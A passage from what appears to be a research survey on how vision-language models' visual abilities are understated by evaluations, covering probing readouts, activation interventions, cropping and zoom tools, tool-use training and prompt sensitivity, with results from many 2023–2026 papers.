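Step-by-step reasoning helps most when the shapes have names. On familiar shapes, it raises the smaller model's accuracy from 54.1% to 97.3%, because the model can write that the reference is a star and then look for a star. On squiggles, it lowers the larger model's accuracy by 19.4 points. This can happen because the model first describes the squiggle in words, a step that a direct answer avoids. The description leaves out most of the shape and may invent features, and the rest of the reasoning builds on it. For example, Qwen3-VL-2B described one squiggle as a tangled mass of lines with a "roof-like" top, then chose a wrong candidate that it described in the same way.

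Missing names probably don't fully explain the drop, because step-by-step reasoning also lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's score by 17.9 points on photographs of celebrities it can identify. Chain-of-thought prompting brought out abilities on BIG-Bench, but whatever the cause of the drop, an evaluation that used only step-by-step answers would understate what Qwen3-VL-8B can do with squiggles by almost 20 points.

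Shahgir and colleagues also looked for the names inside the models using the logit lens, which applies a model's final word-prediction layer to vectors from earlier layers to find the word closest to each. In Gemma-3-12B, a vector from a drawing of a star first gave unrelated words, then "triangle" and "pointed", and finally "star". A vector from a squiggle gave "legs".

### Teaching names and teaching comparison

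If missing names cause the failure, supplying names should fix it. Shahgir and colleagues fine-tuned two small models to name ten squiggles. The training tasks used single images with at most two shapes, so the models did not practice matching shapes across images. One set of names was ordinary nouns such as "brick", another was human names, and a third was random strings such as "0QK2Z2".

All three sets raised direct accuracy. Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 29.0% to 86.0% with ordinary nouns, 70.2% with human names and 62.8% with random strings. Gemma-3-4B started at 30.5% and did best with random strings, at 65.1%. The retrained Qwen model's reasoning shows the shortcut, since it now calls the reference a stack of bricks and looks for bricks among the candidates. Its 86.0% accuracy is higher than the original readout's 74.2%, so training did more than make existing information accessible. The readout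 also improved, so training changed the vectors. The experiment supplies knowledge of ten particular shapes and reveals the model's existing ability to match things by name.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the same models directly on matching, using 1,000 image pairs with squiggles. Qwen3-VL-2B reached 98.7% accuracy on new squiggles of the same complexity, but only 61.4% on much more intricate ones. It also reached 99.0% on small mazes and 62.8% on large ones, although the training set contained no mazes. Since the model had no names for the mazes, it must have learned to compare shapes directly. Some of the improvement carried over to natural images, where accuracy rose from 41.1% to 60.4% on unfamiliar faces and from 32.4% to 38.1% on unnamed points.

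The wide transfer from only a thousand examples suggests that the model already had most of the abilities needed for visual comparison. Donoway and colleagues' measure of how much a model absorbs during fine-tuning would quantify this, but Shahgir and colleagues did not use it.

### The readout has an easier task

Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, disputes part of this account. The MaxSim readout is given the exact location of every point, while the model has to find the labels itself. In Zhang's version of the shape task, each squiggle in the second image is also an exact copy of one in the first. The readout is already nearly perfect on these copies at the output of the vision encoder, before the language model has done anything. It detects that two patches of pixels are identical, which is weak evidence of what the language model has worked out.

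Zhang therefore trained a probe on the vector at the position where the model produces its answer letter, so that the probe and the answer come from the same place. On squiggles, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% of questions correctly, while this probe scored 64% and the location-based readout scored 100%. Most of the apparent gap between the readout and the model's answers came from the readout's advantages. Some models are also biased towards certain letters, so Zhang recalibrated the letter probabilities before comparing, and the probe was still 21.3 points ahead.

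For nameable shapes the corresponding gap was 19.0 points, nearly the same, because names raised the accuracy of the answers and the probe by similar amounts. Shahgir and colleagues found almost no gap for Qwen3-VL-8B on familiar shapes, but the model answered 99.7% of those questions correctly, which leaves almost no room for one. Zhang's nameable shapes were harder. The model named the reference shape correctly about 82% of the time and always found a shape's letter when it had the name, yet it answered the full question correctly only 63% of the time. Asking the two questions separately and combining the answers would therefore give better results than asking the full question.

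The result was different again with real photographs. On SPair-71k, the probe at the answer position did no better than the calibrated answer, so that position held no finished answer that a better prompt could bring out. The visual tokens did contain the match, and a readout on them beat the answer-position probe by 16.3 points. The model had the information it needed for the comparison but had not carried it out successfully. Elicitation would therefore have to make the model do the comparison, whereas when a model has computed an answer but does not report it, one can hope to change how it reports.

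### From decodable to capable

The claim that information is "in" a model needs some care, because in one sense it always is. If a model computes a vector $h$ from an image $X$, then for any answer $Y$

$$I(Y;h)\le I(Y;X),$$

where $I$ is the information that one quantity carries about another. No vector in the network contains more about the house number than the pixels do. With enough labelled plates, a large classifier could learn to read numbers straight from the pixels, and nobody would credit the pixels with the ability to read. Researchers use linear probes because these can do little work of their own, so their success means that the network has already put the information in a convenient form. A linear probe still learns from labels, however, and may learn part of the task.

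Controls limit this problem to different degrees. Chandhok and colleagues retrained their probes on shuffled labels to check whether a probe could score well by fitting arbitrary labels. A probe that learned to distinguish breeds using general-purpose visual features would still pass this control. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in text-only models and uses a harder test. It compares the probes with classifiers that use only surface features of the wording, on queries written to mislead such classifiers. The probes scored higher by about 20 points or more.

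*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports that probes on the encoders of six VLMs could distinguish altered images from unaltered ones in cases where the models' answers hardly changed. Probe accuracy exceeded the rate of changed answers by 0.66 to 0.71. This comparison can make the gap look large because it doesn't subtract the accuracy a probe would get by guessing. If half the images were altered, guessing alone would produce a gap of 0.5 wherever the answers never changed. Some alterations may also be irrelevant to the question, in which case the answer should stay the same.

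Choosing the best layer after seeing the results also inflates a readout's score, as choosing the best of fifty prompts does. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) tested the stored image vectors of every attention head in every layer and reported the best result. They estimate that on a third of the art-style questions in BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, the language model contains the right information but does not use it in its output. Some of that third may be luck, because there were so many heads and layers to choose from. The effect is small for the MaxSim readout. Zhang found that choosing layers on the test data instead of separate data made a difference of at most 1.8 points.

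The most serious objection is that a model may never use the information a probe finds. Zhang tested this by editing the vector at the answer position. Removing the part that the probe reads, or multiplying it by two or four, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. This held even for a point-matching task that Qwen3-VL-8B answers correctly about 77% of the time, so its correct answers there did not depend on that part of the vector. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, found a similar pattern in three VLMs. Evidence for an answer was readable in the middle layers, but only changes to the late layers shifted the output. In *From Perception to Integration* (2026), replacing a model's states with those from another image moved the answer towards that image at some layers but not others.

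A model's internal states can also contain information about parts of an answer without containing the whole answer. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) describes problems in which a model has to pick the right set of items from a list. Probes identified which single items belonged to the solution better than they predicted whether the model's complete answer would be valid.

Under the budgeted definition of capability, decodable information counts as a capability only if some method within the budget turns it into correct outputs. One could treat the model and an attached probe as a single system that solves the task. But if the probe works just as well on the vision encoder alone, its success comes from the encoder and the probe's training labels, and the result is not evidence about the language model.

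### Interventions that restore the answer

Stronger evidence comes from a small change that makes the model itself answer correctly. The readout by Shahgir and colleagues needs no training, so its results can't come from a probe learning the task, but the model still answers incorrectly. The latent interventions on image generators made the model draw the missing picture, and several experiments attempt the equivalent with VLMs.

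Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, asked eleven VLMs which of two objects was closer to the camera. In photographs, closer objects tend to appear lower in the frame. In rendered scenes where this cue pointed to the wrong object, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 42.8% correctly, which is worse than guessing. A linear readout of the two objects' visual tokens was right 99.0% of the time. They had trained the readout on scenes where neither size nor height in the frame predicted depth, so it could not rely on those cues. On photographs, the readout's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 40.3% when they replaced the image with plain grey.

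They then strengthened the signal. They average the visual tokens of each object to get $c_A$ and $c_B$, and measure the difference along the direction $v$ that the probe has learned:

$$z = v^\top (c_A - c_B).$$

If $z$ is positive, the researchers add a multiple of $v$ to the tokens of object A and subtract it from those of object B. If $z$ is negative, they do the reverse. Accuracy rose from 42.8% to 71.4%, and from 50.2% to 90.8% in scenes where apparent size was the misleading cue. The edit uses no correct answers for the test scenes, because the sign of $z$ comes from the model's own vectors. However, the researchers learned $v$ from labelled scenes and tuned the size of the multiple on other scenes. Taking that help into account, the result is good evidence that Qwen3-VL-8B represents depth but gives more weight to a cruder cue.

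The same edit helped some models less. On the scenes with misleading height, it raised Gemma-4-12B's score only from 34.0% to 37.6% and InternVL3-38B's from 24.2% to 32.2%. On real photographs the gains were small, and Gemma-4-12B got worse. Other output formats can also lose depth information. In the two models that *CueClash* (2026) probes, this information reaches the language model, but much of it is missing from the maps they draw of the scene.

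Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, examined attention, the weights a model gives to different parts of its input. They found that the deeper layers of vision-language models attend more to the relevant part of an image than to the rest, even when the answer is wrong. They also propose a fix that doesn't require training the model.

1. On about 100 images in which people have marked the evidence, find the layers whose attention matches the marks best.
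2. For a new question, average the attention of those layers into a map of the image, remove isolated spikes and smooth it.
3. Darken the parts of the image that receive little attention, and ask the question again.

On questions about text in documents and photographs, this raised the share of exactly correct answers by an average of 5.67 points across eight models. Just telling the models to attend to the evidence changed their scores by less than one point. For LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5, the maps came from Qwen2.5-VL because of a memory problem. The largest gain, 11.1 points for the smaller LLaVA-NeXT, therefore includes help from a stronger model. The Qwen and Gemma models used their own attention and still gained about 5.5 points on average.

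Attention shows where a model draws information from, but not what information it gets. A VLM can attend to the plate beside the green door even if the digits were lost when the software shrank the photograph. The answers that the fix corrected are better evidence than the attention maps, because in those cases the model evidently could read the text. Where the answer stayed wrong, the model may have been unable to read it.

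To study how Qwen3-VL-8B matches points across photographs, Zhang identified 32 attention heads that carry information from the first image into the model's processing of the second. Amplifying these heads by sharpening their attention did not improve the answers. Training only these heads on 2,000 labelled pairs, which changes about 0.02% of the model's parameters, raised accuracy on SPair-71k from 43.0% to 71.2%. With 500 pairs the gain was still 23.9 points. Training random heads in the same layers reached 67.7%, so the choice of heads accounted for only a small part of the gain. A little training can thus bring out this ability through many different sets of heads. Whether this counts as elicitation depends on whether the elicitation budget includes a few hundred labelled examples.

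*A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL on short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums, with the lines in random order. The model counted the shapes far better when given the drawing than when given the program. On the programs, it did no better than the text-only model from which its developers had built it. Probes found no more visual structure in its vectors for the program than in those of the text-only model.

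Singh and colleagues then used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own internal states. One copy of the VLM receives the drawing and stays fixed. A second copy receives only the program, and training pushes its vectors at the start of the answer towards those of the first copy, in every layer. Neither copy gets the question or the correct counts. The second copy became clearly better at counting shapes from programs, even with up to eight shapes after training on at most four. The gains were modest when the prompt already contained worked examples, and the method has so far had only this one synthetic test. Although the training signal came from the model itself, this looks more like creating an ability than revealing one, because the probes had found nothing extra on the text side. The model could already count shapes in pictures, and the training extended that ability to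 text.

### Larger models

The gap between readout and answer often shrinks as models grow. Shahgir and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL's readout for named points stayed between 68.4% and 68.7% at all three sizes, while its best text answer rose from 57.4% to 65.3%. Here the small model's readout roughly predicted what a larger language model would get from similar visual information. Gemma-3's gap on squiggles fell from 59.4 points at 4B to 46.4 at 12B. In tests by Chandhok and colleagues, LLaVA-NeXT's written answers about dog breeds improved from 31.0% at 7B to 49.4% at 34B, while encoder probes stayed at about 90%.

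The trend with model size has exceptions. InternVL3.5's gap on squiggles grew from 50 points at 2B to 57.8 at 14B, and Qwen3-VL's score on Zou and Marttinen's scenes with misleading size fell from 54.8% at 4B to 34.6% at 32B. The encoder may also explain part of the overall trend in Qwen3-VL, since Zhang notes that the 2B and 4B versions share one encoder and the 8B and 32B versions share another. Shahgir and colleagues measured a squiggle gap of 45.2 points at 2B and 43.3 at 4B, but only 29.0 at 8B, where the encoder changes.

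These experiments used open models because probing requires access to a model's internal vectors. Only the companies that run the strongest commercial models, and evaluators they give access to, can measure the gap in those models. Other testers can only change things outside the model, such as the image.

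## Cropping, marking and zooming: the same model given a better view

Anyone who can send an image to a model can draw on it first. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used this to get around a weakness of GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model at the time. The model described scenes well but seemed unable to say where things were. When the researchers gave it descriptions such as "the laptop behind the beer bottle" and asked for the coordinates of a box around the object, 25.7% of its boxes overlapped the correct box by at least half.

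Set-of-Mark prompting needs no training and works as follows.

1. A separate segmentation model, which divides images into objects and their parts, outlines the regions.
2. A program writes a number on each region, placed so that it does not land on a smaller object in front.
3. GPT-4V receives the marked image and answers with a number, and the program looks up the matching outline.

Accuracy rose 60 points to 86.4%, about level with specialised models trained for the task. Although the sample was small, 177 objects in 100 images, because the researchers had to enter every image into ChatGPT by hand, the gain is far too large to be luck. GPT-4V could evidently tell which laptop the description referred to, but had trouble writing the laptop's position as coordinates.

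The segmentation model solved part of the problem by drawing the outlines, which turned an open task into a choice among numbered regions. On a related task that scores the outline itself, replacing the automatic outlines with correct ones raised the score from 75.6 to 90.1. The marks also help only models that can interpret them, and two open models of the time, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, hardly could. Marks can mislead too. GPT-4V once gave a backpack's number when asked for the person wearing it, and Yang and colleagues advise against numeric marks on images that already contain numbers. In the street photograph, a model might mistake the mark "7" on the green door for the house number.

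### Models that crop for themselves

Newer models can edit the image themselves. In January 2026, Google added Agentic Vision to Gemini 3 Flash. *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans what to look at, writes Python code to crop, rotate or annotate the image, and inspects the resulting image before answering or editing again. To count the fingers on a hand, for example, it draws a numbered box on each finger, much like Set-of-Mark but without a separate segmentation model.

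Google reports that turning on code execution improves quality by 5 to 10% on most vision benchmarks. Some of this gain may come from doing arithmetic in code rather than from seeing the image better. Doshi adds that Gemini 3 Flash zooms in on small details without being told to, but at the time needed an explicit prompt to rotate an image. A tester who enabled the tool but never mentioned rotation could therefore have underestimated how well the model can read a sideways photograph.

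The gain can be much larger on questions about tiny details. *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 questions about crowded street views, shelves, maps and documents. In 99% of them, the object needed to answer the question takes up at most 1% of the image. The paper tests nine models in four settings: with the question alone, with the full image, with the full image and a crop tool, and with a crop tool that returned only black rectangles. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the models, and the average number of crops per question with the working tool.

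| Model | Question only | Full image, no tool | Black crops | Real crops | Crops per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.67 | 16.33 | 12.00 | 56.00 | 3.72 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.67 | 15.11 | 13.33 | 48.00 | 3.91 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 8.00 | 13.11 | 13.33 | 36.78 | 6.37 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.33 | 14.33 | 8.33 | 31.22 | 11.07 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 5.67 | 8.33 | 7.67 | 11.44 | 1.58 |

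Testing only the full image would have shown little difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, but with a crop tool the two models are 25 points apart. For comparison, the majority answer of three people was right on 63.00% of the questions, and none of the three was right on about a quarter. The models were current in early 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

GPT-5.4 made three times as many crops as Gemini 3.1 Pro but gained less than half as much. Qwen3-VL-235B usually stopped after one or two crops. The cropping tool corrected 26 of Qwen's answers and made 17 correct ones wrong, while for Gemini 3.1 Pro it corrected 129 and made 15 wrong.

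### What the black crops show

A cropping tool gives the model extra turns, more text to write and a reason to reconsider, as well as a better view. The black crops remove only the picture. With them, every model scored between 6.67% and 15.33%, so the gains on VisualNeedle come from what the crops show. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the answers that did not match the reference exactly, so its lead over other models calls for some caution. The choice of judge can't explain the difference between real and black crops, since the same judge scored both.

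However, black crops are not a neutral control. Eight of the nine models did worse with them than with no tool, perhaps because the models take a black rectangle as a sign that something has gone wrong. On HR-Bench, an older test with high-resolution images, Qwen3.5-Plus scored 38.5% with black crops and 47.5% with the question alone. Comparing cropping with no tool therefore gives a fairer estimate of what cropping adds. By that measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro gains 39.67 points instead of 44.

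On V\*, a popular benchmark of small details, all nine models still scored between 75.92% and 87.43% with black crops. Chen and colleagues conclude that models can largely solve such benchmarks without relying much on what their crops show. The models still had the full image and may have seen the answer there. With the question alone, they scored only 32 to 46%, so most of them must have got a good deal of information from the full image. A high V\* score with tools is therefore poor evidence that a model can search an image.

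### Finding and recognising

VisualNeedle requires a model to find the right spot and then recognise what is there. *Zooming without Zooming* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2026) separates these steps with ZoomBench, a set of 845 questions that each come with a crop of the region needed to answer them. Models answer once from the full image and once from the crop. Gemini 3 Flash scored 59.3% on full images and 78.3% on crops. GPT-5.1 rose from 47.2% to 70.1%, and the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 37.9% to 63.1%. Counting stayed hard even with the crop, with the tested models averaging 55.9%.

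The difference of about 20 points may reflect more than how badly models search, because a crop also removes distracting surroundings, spreads the object over more visual tokens and, if software had shrunk the photograph, restores lost detail. Researchers have credited each of these effects for the benefit of zooming, usually based on average scores, which can't show what the model needed to answer a given question.

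### Four ways to look again

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, separated these effects by examining failures one at a time. They tested three open models (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B) on questions from V\*, ZoomBench and TextVQA, which tests reading text in photographs. They shrank each image to a chosen size before the model's first look and kept an exact copy of what the encoder received. The strongest shrinkage left one pixel in 17, or about a quarter of the original width and height. At that setting, the 60-pixel digits on the house with the green door would be about 15 pixels tall.

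When a model answered wrongly, the researchers used the benchmark's annotations to find the region containing the answer and gave the model a second look at it. They compared four ways of doing this, ordered by the resources each required.

1. **Reused tokens.** The language model receives the region's visual tokens from the first look again, and the encoder does not run.
2. **Isolated region.** The encoder processes the region without its surroundings, at the same size as before.
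3. **Enlarged seen pixels.** The researchers crop the region from the shrunken image and enlarge it. The encoder spreads it over more tokens, but the crop contains no new detail.
4. **New pixels.** They crop the region from the original photograph and bring it to the same size as the enlarged crop, so the two differ only in detail.

When V\* images were shrunk the most, a typical region measured 56 by 56 pixels and took up only four tokens in Qwen2.5-VL's first pass. Enlarging the region to 448 by 448 pixels gives it 256 tokens.

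Each second look had a sham control, the same operation on a random region of the same size. A sham also lengthens the prompt, adds a second image and gives the model another chance to change its answer, so it measures how often these things alone correct a mistake. To count as a fix, an answer had to be correct and also reasonably confident. For multiple-choice questions, this meant

$$\log p(\text{correct}) - \log \sum_{o \neq \text{correct}} p(o) > 0,$$

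so the right option had to be more probable than all the others together.

Ge and colleagues collected 2,753 rescued failures, which are questions that a model first got wrong and then got right with new pixels, but not with new pixels from a random region. They took the 2,202 cases in which the first image had lost at least half its pixels and classified each by the simplest second look that fixed it when the sham version of that look did not. They left out the other cases because the enlarged and the new pixels are nearly the same when fewer pixels are lost.

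### Most rescues needed no new pixels

With images shrunk 17-fold, enlarging the pixels that the model had already received fixed 47 to 73% of the rescued failures, depending on the model and benchmark. Enlarging a random region fixed 1 to 3%. In one photograph, a person could still see in the shrunken crop that a bag was purple, but Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly only after the researchers enlarged those pixels. For a question about a dog, isolating the region was enough. For a spider on a sail, the model needed the original photograph and called the spider a bird in every view that didn't use it.

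The table shows the smallest intervention that was enough to correct each failure, as a percentage of all the Qwen2.5-VL-7B failures that were corrected. The enlarged-pixels column excludes failures that a smaller intervention had already corrected, so its figures are lower than the 47 to 73% above.

| Benchmark | Shrinkage | Reused tokens | Isolated region | Enlarged seen pixels | New pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
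| V\* | 17-fold | 9 | 17 | 45 | 28 |
| V\* | 4-fold | 21 | 17 | 40 | 21 |
| ZoomBench | 17-fold | 9 | 14 | 40 | 38 |
| ZoomBench | 4-fold | 19 | 28 | 29 | 24 |
| TextVQA | 18-fold | 6 | 9 | 33 | 51 |
| TextVQA | 4-fold | 22 | 17 | 37 | 24 |

At the strongest shrinkage, an average of 50% of each model's rescues on TextVQA needed new pixels, compared with 41% on ZoomBench and 23% on V\*. At 4-fold shrinkage, these shares fell to 23%, 23% and 12%. In the 304 cases where a zoom rescued the same model on the same question at both settings, the share that needed new pixels also fell, from 45% to 16%. Researchers who blamed lost detail and those who blamed clutter or small size may therefore all have been right about the resolution they tested.

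Even these shares are probably too high. The count includes only failures that new pixels fixed, so any chance error with the enlarged crop is counted as a need for more detail. The amount of enlargement also matters. The benefit levelled off when objects were 6 to 12 times their first size per side. Text needed about 4 times and became harder to read when enlarged much further. If a correct answer at any of the sizes tried counts, 68 to 94% of these failures at the strongest shrinkage needed no new pixels. Trying many sizes also makes a lucky answer more likely, but random regions fixed only 2 to 14% of the failures under the same rule.

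Enlarging cannot add information about the scene, but an object that shared one token with its surroundings then fills dozens, so the encoder and the language model do correspondingly more computation on it. Enlarging helps even beyond the resolution of the original photograph. Rendering the original pixels at twice their native size per side fixed another 8 to 27% of the object failures. When the two Qwen models received V\* images at full resolution from the start, so that zooming could add no detail, it still raised accuracy by 11 to 15 points.

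### Are the first tokens enough?

Reusing tokens fixed only 4 to 19% of the rescued failures at the strongest shrinkage. This may not contradict the evidence from probes that the needed information often survives inside the model, because putting the same tokens back into the prompt is a crude way to make a model use them.

In *Thinking Once Is Enough*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead intervene in the middle of the language model. At one chosen layer, for each object named in the question and for the question as a whole, they find the smallest set of visual tokens that receives a fixed share of its attention. They keep these tokens and replace the rest with averages over the cells of a grid, so the later layers process fewer tokens and most of the clutter is gone. The encoder runs only once, and nothing is cropped. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on V\* rose from 79.1% to 89.0%. Across five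 models the average gain was 3.1 points, and one model gained nothing.

Mao and colleagues ran these tests at high resolution, where Ge and colleagues also found that reuse and isolation help more, so the two results are compatible. The share that reused tokens can fix is best read as a minimum. Removing the averaged background lowered the mean score over three benchmarks by 3.3 points, probably because questions about relations between objects depend on the surroundings. Mao and colleagues say that their method cannot recover detail that the encoder has lost.

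### The cost of not knowing where to look

The most important limit of the zoom experiment is that the benchmark's annotations supplied the right region. When Ge and colleagues asked the models to mark the region themselves on the most strongly shrunken images, their boxes covered the centre of the target for only 19 to 62% of the questions. With these boxes, 33 to 78% of the failures that the annotated regions had rescued stayed wrong, whichever kind of second look the models got. For these models, finding the region was often a bigger obstacle than recognising what it contained.

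The percentages also describe only failures that zooming can fix. Even with crops from the original photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered only 39% of ZoomBench questions correctly and confidently after the strongest initial shrinkage. All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. A larger model may search better or extract more information from a few tokens, so the percentages should not be applied to it without a new test.

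### Training with the tool

Developers now train models to crop, usually with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. If the trained model scores higher with its tool, it is tempting to conclude that it has learned to use the tool. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tested this by saving 21 checkpoints during training and running each one with and without the crop tool. Let $A_{\text{tool}}(t)$ and $A_{\text{free}}(t)$ be the two accuracies at time $t$, and let $G(t)=A_{\text{tool}}(t)-A_{\text{free}}(t)$ be the tool's advantage. Then

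$$A_{\text{tool}}(t)-A_{\text{tool}}(0) = \big[A_{\text{free}}(t)-A_{\text{free}}(0)\big] + \big[G(t)-G(0)\big].$$

The first bracket is the improvement that would appear without the tool, and the second is the change in what the tool contributes. Ma and colleagues summed the absolute value of each over training. The second bracket made up 30% of the total for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no earlier training with a crop tool, and 22% for Qwen3-VL-8B, which had. For Qwen3-VL-8B the second bracket was negative because the model improved faster without the tool than with it, so the tool became less useful.

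The researchers also repeated the training without the tool. Tool-free accuracy ended at 64.4% for Qwen2.5-VL and 67.8% for Qwen3-VL, compared with 63.6% and 68.1% after training with the tool. This further suggests that practice on questions about small details produced most of the improvement, whether or not the model could crop during training.

Training changed how the models handled the tool, mainly by making it less harmful to their accuracy. Before training, offering the tool lowered Qwen2.5-VL's average accuracy from 48.4% to 42.2% but raised Qwen3-VL's from 53.0% to 61.2%. When the researchers described the tool to Qwen3-VL and then blocked its use, accuracy fell to 40.0%. An evaluation that offers a crop tool that never works could therefore understate Qwen3-VL's accuracy by 13 points compared with one that offers no tool.

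The trained models made fewer such errors, but they hardly got better at using crops on the questions that remained hard. The researchers examined 370 questions from three benchmarks that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong throughout, both with the tool and without it. The model never used the tool on 271 of them, and in a sample of 100 of these, it should have used it on 82. On the other 99, it chose the wrong region 52 times and found the right region but still answered wrongly 37 times. In the remaining 10, the detail was too hard to make out even in the right crop. A score with a tool is therefore still only a lower bound on what a model can do, because the model may not use the tool or may crop the wrong region.

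Wei and colleagues found the same thing by a different method. When they switched off the tools of two models trained to use them, the average score over four benchmarks fell only slightly, from 74.4% to 72.4% for DeepEyes and from 74.0% to 73.4% for Thyme.

### Removing the tool

If most of the improvement doesn't depend on the tool, one could use zooming only during training. Wei and colleagues do this as follows.

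1. Software picks a small region that covers less than a tenth of an image and crops it.
2. Large teacher models write questions about the crop and answer them. A question stays in the training set only if their answers largely agree.
3. The smaller student model gets the same question with the full image, on which a box marks the region, and reinforcement learning rewards it for the teachers' answer.
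4. At test time there is no box and no crop.

After training on 74,000 such questions, Qwen3-VL-8B's score on full ZoomBench images rose from 37.9% to 58.1%. Wei and colleagues built ZoomBench with much the same procedure as the training data, so some of this gain may come from familiarity with the kind of question. The model also improved on other tests, though by less, from 86.4% to 91.1% on V\* and from 74.6% to 82.0% on the hardest version of HR-Bench. Over four benchmarks, the trained model averaged 81.9% without a tool, while the original averaged 79.1% with one.

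They describe this as teaching the model to zoom in its head, but the two views of ZoomBench suggest that this explains only part of the improvement. The student's score also rose from 63.1% to 73.4% on the ready-made crops, where it only had to recognise what was in front of it, without searching. That gain was roughly half as large as the one on the full images.

### Revealed or supplied

A correct answer after a second look is evidence that the model can do the parts of the task it still had to do itself. When a tester enlarges pixels that the model has already received, the model still has to recognise the object. The enlargement adds no information about the object, and enlarging random regions almost never helps, so a correct answer shows an ability to recognise the object that wasn't apparent on the first look. It doesn't show that the model can find the object, because the tester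 supplied the location.

An enlarged crop of the original photograph, like the one of the house number, gives the model new detail as well as showing it where to look. The earlier failure is then weak evidence about the model's ability to recognise the object, since the shrunken photograph may have contained nothing legible. It still counts as a failure if the budget includes no way to crop the original photograph.

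When the model chooses its own crops, as on VisualNeedle, it also does the searching itself, and the tool only returns parts of an image that the tester had already provided. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 56.00% is therefore revealed ability for any budget that includes a crop tool, and its 16.33% is a weak lower bound. Set-of-Mark is a mixed case because GPT-4V itself chose among the numbered regions, but another model outlined them.

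Training is harder to classify. Ma and colleagues left the vision encoder unchanged, so their models must have improved by making better use of the visual tokens it already produced. That suggests elicitation, although the training took about 15,000 examples with known answers. The distilled model learned from the judgements of much larger teacher models, and its better recognition on ready-made crops could well have come from them.

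Comparing against random crops also misses one way a tester can hint at the answer. If the question is whether a photograph contains a knife, cropping to the knife strongly suggests that the answer is yes. A random crop gives no such hint, so a model that does better on the knife crop could appear to have recognized the knife when it only followed the hint. Testers can check for this by editing the knife out of the photograph and cropping to the same spot. A model that relies on the hint will still say yes.

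## Wording, answer format and task scope: where tests understate and where they overstate

A model's score depends on the question as well as the image. An awkward prompt, a strict answer format or a narrow task can make a test understate what the model can do. A test can also overstate the model's ability if the model can work out the answer from the question alone.

### Sixty-one ways to ask

*Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested ten vision-language models on the same multiple-choice questions with 61 prompts. The simplest prompt asked for the letter of the right option. Others put the options in a structured data format, asked for step-by-step reasoning, contained spelling mistakes, threatened a penalty, offered a $100 tip or told the model to act as a careless student. The questions came from three benchmarks: MMStar (single images), MMMU-Pro (university subjects,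 often with several images) and MVBench (video).

The choice of prompt changed accuracy by up to 15%, depending on the model. Chance explains little of this, since repeated runs of the open models on MMStar had a standard deviation below 0.3 percentage points. Some of the spread is harmless because it shows only that the models followed instructions. For example, the careless-student prompt roughly halved the scores of the two proprietary models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

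To reduce the influence of such extremes, Ismithdeen and colleagues drop the six best and six worst prompts for each model and average the scores on the rest. This trimmed average describes typical behaviour rather than capability. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-4o scored 53.5% with the simplest prompt, 4.8 points behind Gemini 1.5 Pro, but GPT-4o's trimmed average was 57.8%, 0.8 points ahead of Gemini's. A leaderboard that uses only one prompt can therefore rank two models in the wrong order.

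No prompt suited every model. The proprietary models did better when they could reason before answering and worse when they could reply only with a letter. The open models did best with short, direct instructions, and requests for reasoning or structured formats tended to lower their scores. InternVL2.5-1B scored 50.0% on MMStar with the simplest prompt, but its trimmed average was 43.6%. All ten models date from 2024, so the specific advice may be out of date. Giving every model the same prompt can still understate some models' abilities more than others', even though it looks fair.

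### Models that have not learned to follow instructions

The problem is worse for base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. If a base model is given a photograph, a question and the words "reply with the letter only", it may continue with a second question. The test then marks it wrong even if it could read the photograph.

*Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), the technical report on a 32-billion-parameter base model, warns that standard prompts can make it hard to separate visual understanding from instruction following. Its evaluation uses examples instead of instructions.

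1. The developers rewrite every benchmark question in the same question-and-answer layout.
2. They put three solved examples before the test question, so that the model can infer the answer format.
3. The model continues the text, always choosing the most probable next token.
4. A program checks letters, numbers and coordinates for an exact match, and a language model judges open answers.

With this method, Youtu-VL 2.0 averaged 63.16% over 25 multimodal benchmarks, close to the 63.77% of a similar-sized Qwen3.5 base model.

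Examples don't completely solve the format problem. On MMLU-Pro, a text-only test, the large base model MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 43.42%, while the smaller MiMo-V2.5 scored 66.26%. *Youtu-VL 2.0* attributes the low score to the larger model sometimes ignoring the format of the examples. The paper scored the related test MMLU by comparing the probabilities that each model assigned to the given options, so neither model had to write an answer. The larger model led on that test by 89.07% to 86.22%. Comparing probabilities is a useful check when a model's written answers look implausibly bad.

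Solved examples can hint at the answer as well as show its format. For example, three counting questions with the answers 2, 3 and 4 suggest that the next answer is a small number. A tester can measure how much such hints help by keeping the examples and removing only the test question's image.

### Findings that nobody asked for

A narrow task can hide an ability even when the model understands the prompt. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) combined eight descriptions of a lung nodule with eight dangerous findings, such as a collapsed lung under pressure, to make 64 short radiology cases. The cases were text, so this part of the study did not test vision. Four models received each case with three instructions.

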